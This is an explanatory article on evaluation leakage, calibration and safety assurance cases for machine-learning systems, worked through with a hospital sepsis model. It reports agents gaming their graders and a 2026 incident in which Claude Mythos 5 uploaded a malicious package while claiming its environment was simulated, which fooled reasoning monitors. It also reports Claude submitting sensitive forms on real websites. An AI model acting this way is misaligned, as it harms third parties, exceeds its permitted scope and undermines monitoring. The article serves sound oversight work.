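A leaked test set can make a model look more accurate and better calibrated than it is. Suppose a model answers new questions with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 75% right, so its calibration error is 0.15. On leaked questions, it has a confidence of 0.99 and gets 99% right. If half the test has leaked, its measured accuracy rises to 87% and its calibration error falls to 0.075. Likewise, a hospital model that relies on length of stay can be well calibrated on old records but fail at admission, when the length of stay isn't yet known.

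The check is more informative when repeated on new questions. If a model is calibrated on a public test but overconfident on a new one of the same kind, it may have memorised the public questions. The new questions may also be harder, which is a problem when comparing accuracy too. Comparing the model with one that was not exposed to the public questions would help to check this. If the model is equally overconfident on both tests, post-training is a more likely cause than a leak, though a leak is still possible.

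Artificial Analysis compared the net scores of 86 models on public and private questions. The average was 0.2 points lower on the public questions, so there was no sign that publishing questions had raised scores in general. An individual model could still have benefited from a leak, and net scores do not show whether any model's stated confidence was justified.

Reward hacking can make a model's confidence look justified when it isn't, because a calibration check repeats the mistakes of the grader it relies on. Suppose an agent writes 100 programs and states 95% confidence in each. If 95 pass the visible tests, the agent appears perfectly calibrated. But if only 60 pass hidden tests that it could not exploit, its calibration error is 0.35.

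## Combining the checks into an assurance case

An assurance case sets out what each result is meant to show and what it depends on. Someone has to write this down to notice that an accuracy score and a calibration check rely on the same faulty grader. According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries, including car manufacturing and healthcare, have since adopted them.

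### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes an assurance case as a tree. The top claim rests on narrower claims, and the lowest claims rest on evidence, meaning records of observations or experiments.

An argument must justify each step up the tree. For example, the claim that a set of random tests was sound might rest on three narrower claims: the grader judges results correctly, the procedure is sound, and the tested software is the software in use. The argument also needs a side claim that nothing else could invalidate the tests, because otherwise all three claims could be true and the conclusion still false.

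Good evidence also has to be less likely if the claim is false. For evidence e and claim c, one measure of its weight is

weight = [P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

Suppose a good hospital model passes a test 90% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time. A pass then has a weight of 0.8. If leaked test records raise the bad model's pass rate to 80%, the weight falls to about 0.06.

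Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on these probabilities, because they are human judgements. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* also found little evidence that any method of calculating confidence in a whole argument gives trustworthy results in practice. It is still useful to ask informally whether a bad model would have produced the same evidence.

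### A case for a hospital risk model

A hospital might use a model to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis and have an agent retrain it every month on recent records. The agent chooses the features, writes the code and submits a new version. The hospital's top claim might be: "For the next six months, on this hospital's adult wards, every version in use will flag at least 60% of patients who develop sepsis, and at least one alert in five will be correct."

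| Supporting claim | Evidence | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Every input exists at the time of prediction, and no patient is in both training and test data | Provenance records and split registry | Some patients have two hospital numbers |
| The model reaches the required levels on new patients | Test on patients admitted after training ended | The agent could read their records |
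| It also reaches them on unfamiliar wards | Tests on wards left out of training | The laboratory changes its blood test |
| Staff know when to distrust an estimate | Novelty alarms and calibration on new patients | Staff ignore the alarms because most are false |
| The agent did not game its grader | Evaluator outside the agent's reach, and transcript review | The reviewer makes the same mistakes as the agent |

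The case also needs a side claim that this list is complete, which is the hardest part to support. Even if the top claim is true, the model may not help patients, because doctors may already suspect sepsis when the alert arrives.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), describes an established way to produce such a case. It divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, model learning, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a written argument. The process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence in all, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to a car's emergency braking for pedestrians.

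AMLAS focuses on supervised learning that is finished before deployment and was not designed for a model that an agent keeps changing. It does require developers to repeat the deployment stage for every update, but the hospital should repeat verification too. Monthly updates leave little data for that. If 2,000 patients arrive each month and 5% develop sepsis, the new test has only 100 sepsis cases. A version that catches 55% of cases on average would score 60% or more on such a test nearly one time in five. Quarterly updates would give 300 cases and cut the margin of error from about 10 percentage points to 6.

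### AMLAS and the standard for road vehicles

The corresponding document for the car industry is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024). It covers safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds. Hawkins (2025) explains its data and testing requirements in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, and All About Industries describes its monitoring requirements.

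| | AMLAS | ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data, in separate sets for development, internal testing and verification | A managed life cycle for datasets, analysis of how gaps in the data could cause harm, and a traceable link to the safety requirements |
| Testing | At least one verification activity for each safety requirement, using data hidden from the developers | Pass/fail criteria for every test case, and tests of the AI component both alone and within the larger system |
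| Monitoring | Checks on inputs, outputs and assumptions during use, with a planned response to errors | Continuous safety monitoring, collection of field data and controlled updates |

AMLAS explicitly addresses leakage by having the verification team log how it kept its data from the developers. The developers use the internal test data to choose between candidate models, so in ordinary machine-learning terms those data are partly validation data, and the verification data are the real test set.

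Hawkins illustrates ISO/PAS 8800 with a camera system that must detect stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres. The developers have about 52,000 images from German roads and set aside 20% of each class for internal testing. People outside the development team build the verification set, which includes difficult combinations such as fog, poor light and partly hidden signs.

A critical reader could still find weaknesses. If several images show the same physical sign, splitting the data by image would put near-copies in both the training and test sets. The developers remove signs that do not exist in Britain, where the car is meant to drive, but that does not show how well the system will work there.

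ISO considered adding a second part on general requirements to ISO/PAS 8800 but abandoned the proposal in March 2026, according to the listing for ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*. Aviation rules for AI are still in development. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has consulted on general AI guidance and planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply that guidance to particular areas of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

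### Which check catches which failure

In the table, "detects" means a check can reveal the failure when done well, and "limits" means it can reduce the failure or its harm.

| Check | Test leakage | Contamination | Memorisation | Grader gaming | Distribution shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance review | Detects | Detects, with access to the training data | Limits | Misses | Limits |
| Fresh tests | Detects | Detects | Misses | Detects some | Detects some |
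| OOD tests | Detects some | Detects some | Misses | Detects some | Detects |
| OOD detection | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Limits |
| Calibration | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Detects some |
| Transcript review | Detects some | Detects some | Detects some | Detects | Misses |

If a model has learned to exploit the grader, testing it on new questions will reveal this only if the grader changes too. Calibration checks miss data leakage unless someone repeats them on clean data.

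Most of the checks miss memorisation because they test how well a system works, not what it has stored. A transcript shows memorised records only if the model writes them out. The hospital therefore needs a separate claim about patients' privacy, supported by extraction and membership tests or by differentially private training.

### Shared causes of error

Several checks that depend on the same data give less assurance than they seem to. Suppose the hospital uses 2,000 supposedly unseen records to measure accuracy, set the novelty threshold and fit the calibration map, which converts the model's raw confidence into a probability. Half the records belong to patients who were also in the training data. The model is right for 98% of these patients and 80% of new ones, but its raw confidence is the same for both groups.

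| | On the 2,000 records | On new patients |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89% | 80% |
| Ordinary patients flagged as novel | 5% | 10% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.09 |

The staff chose a threshold that flags 5% of the records, or 100. Patients from the training data almost never look novel, so nearly all 100 flags fall on the 1,000 new patients, or about 10% of that group. The calibration map assigns 89% confidence to answers that are right only 80% of the time for new patients. The same leak makes all three results wrong, yet they seem to support one another.

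If three checks each had a 10% chance of being misleading and their errors were independent, all three would be misleading in one case in 1,000. If the errors had a single shared cause, that could rise to one case in ten. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists a similar problem in a safety case for advanced AI, where two claims rest on the same substitute evaluation.

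The hospital can reduce this risk by using different patients for each purpose and recording which data each result depends on. For more critical systems, AMLAS recommends more independence, such as data from different hospitals or a verification team from another organisation.

A reviewer can also share an error with the system it reviews. In a 2026 cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly stating that its environment was simulated. Anthropic later found that new monitors reading the model's reasoning would have missed the incident because they accepted this claim. Other monitors, designed to block dangerous actions as they happen, caught it reliably in tests.

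### What 300 clean runs can show

Suppose the hospital tests its agent in 300 independent runs and finds no cheating. If the true rate of cheating is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% gives the exact form of the 3/n limit used earlier for cheating rates:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

The runs therefore support a failure rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. One failure in the 300 runs would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

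An agent that makes 12 updates a year and cheats on 1% of them has an 11% chance of cheating at least once in a given year. Across 50 hospitals, it would cheat on about six updates a year.

The limit is much weaker if the runs are not independent. If the hospital tests 30 situations ten times each, and the agent always behaves the same way in a given situation, it has only 30 independent observations and the limit rises to about 10%.

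The calculation also applies only to the tested version and to conditions like those in the test. If the agent's provider replaces the underlying language model, the old runs give no firm limit for the new one. The runs also don't cover situations that nobody included in the test. Before its incidents, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within its permitted scope.

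### Gaps in coverage

An improvement on one measure of reliability need not carry over to the others. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, funded a Stanford team that tested more than 500 image models on recognising animals, classifying cancer and identifying land use. The team compared five measures:

- accuracy on data like the training data
- accuracy on slightly different data
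- detection of very different data
- calibration
- resistance to deliberately altered inputs

Almost every change to training improved only one of the five. For example, adding edited copies of images affected accuracy on slightly different data but did not clearly improve calibration or the detection of unfamiliar inputs. The main exception was starting from a pre-trained model, which improved the combined reliability score by more than 10% but slightly reduced accuracy on familiar data.

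The hospital therefore cannot assume that an update with better accuracy has kept its calibration or its novelty detection. It should repeat every check on every version. The CSET results also suggest that a measure nobody tested, such as the effect on patients, may not improve with the others.

A very large review can also miss relevant records. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The automated search that selected the transcripts had missed a set from other runs with internet access. Anthropic discovered that set in August, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

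Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported less serious cases, including some in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have.

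Finding all four known incidents is encouraging but weak evidence that the search would find others. A search that detects only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. For the hospital, whether any transcripts are missing matters more than how many were reviewed. It could check for missing transcripts by comparing the set it has with an independent list of runs, such as the computing bills.

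### Confirmation bias and stated defeaters

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system to be approved, so they may look for evidence that supports approval and neglect the rest. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson is the best-known critic of safety cases on these grounds. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) links this criticism to the official review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft, which called the aircraft's safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

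*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, two of whom helped to write AMLAS, accept this objection as credible. Feakins and colleagues describe a related objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. They reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence of risk, from the start of development until the system is retired.

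To counter confirmation bias, Bloomfield and Rushby make the case include a search for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim may be false or its evidence inadequate. If the hospital's test records have leaked, the accuracy score no longer supports the claim, although the claim may still be true. If new results show that the model catches only 45% of sepsis cases, they contradict the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest writing a case for the opposite conclusion. Some doubts will remain, but the people writing the case must record them and decide openly whether to accept them.

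Outside review is another safeguard, though it often comes only near the end. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models' reasoning referred to the internet as a simulation. It later acknowledged that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' statements. Staff found the overlooked transcripts while gathering material for METR, which is conducting an independent investigation. This is only one example, but it suggests that preparing for an outside review can expose gaps.

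The hospital also needs a way to track the doubts. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, found that current records of defeaters are often inconsistent, which makes them hard to audit and can create false confidence. They propose a standard card for each defeater. The hospital's card for "the agent may be able to read the test records" would state who raised the doubt, which version it concerns, what staff did about it, what risk remains and what would reopen the question, such as a change in the agent's access rights. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards in two case studies but have not yet run user studies, so it is not yet known whether the cards reduce confirmation bias.
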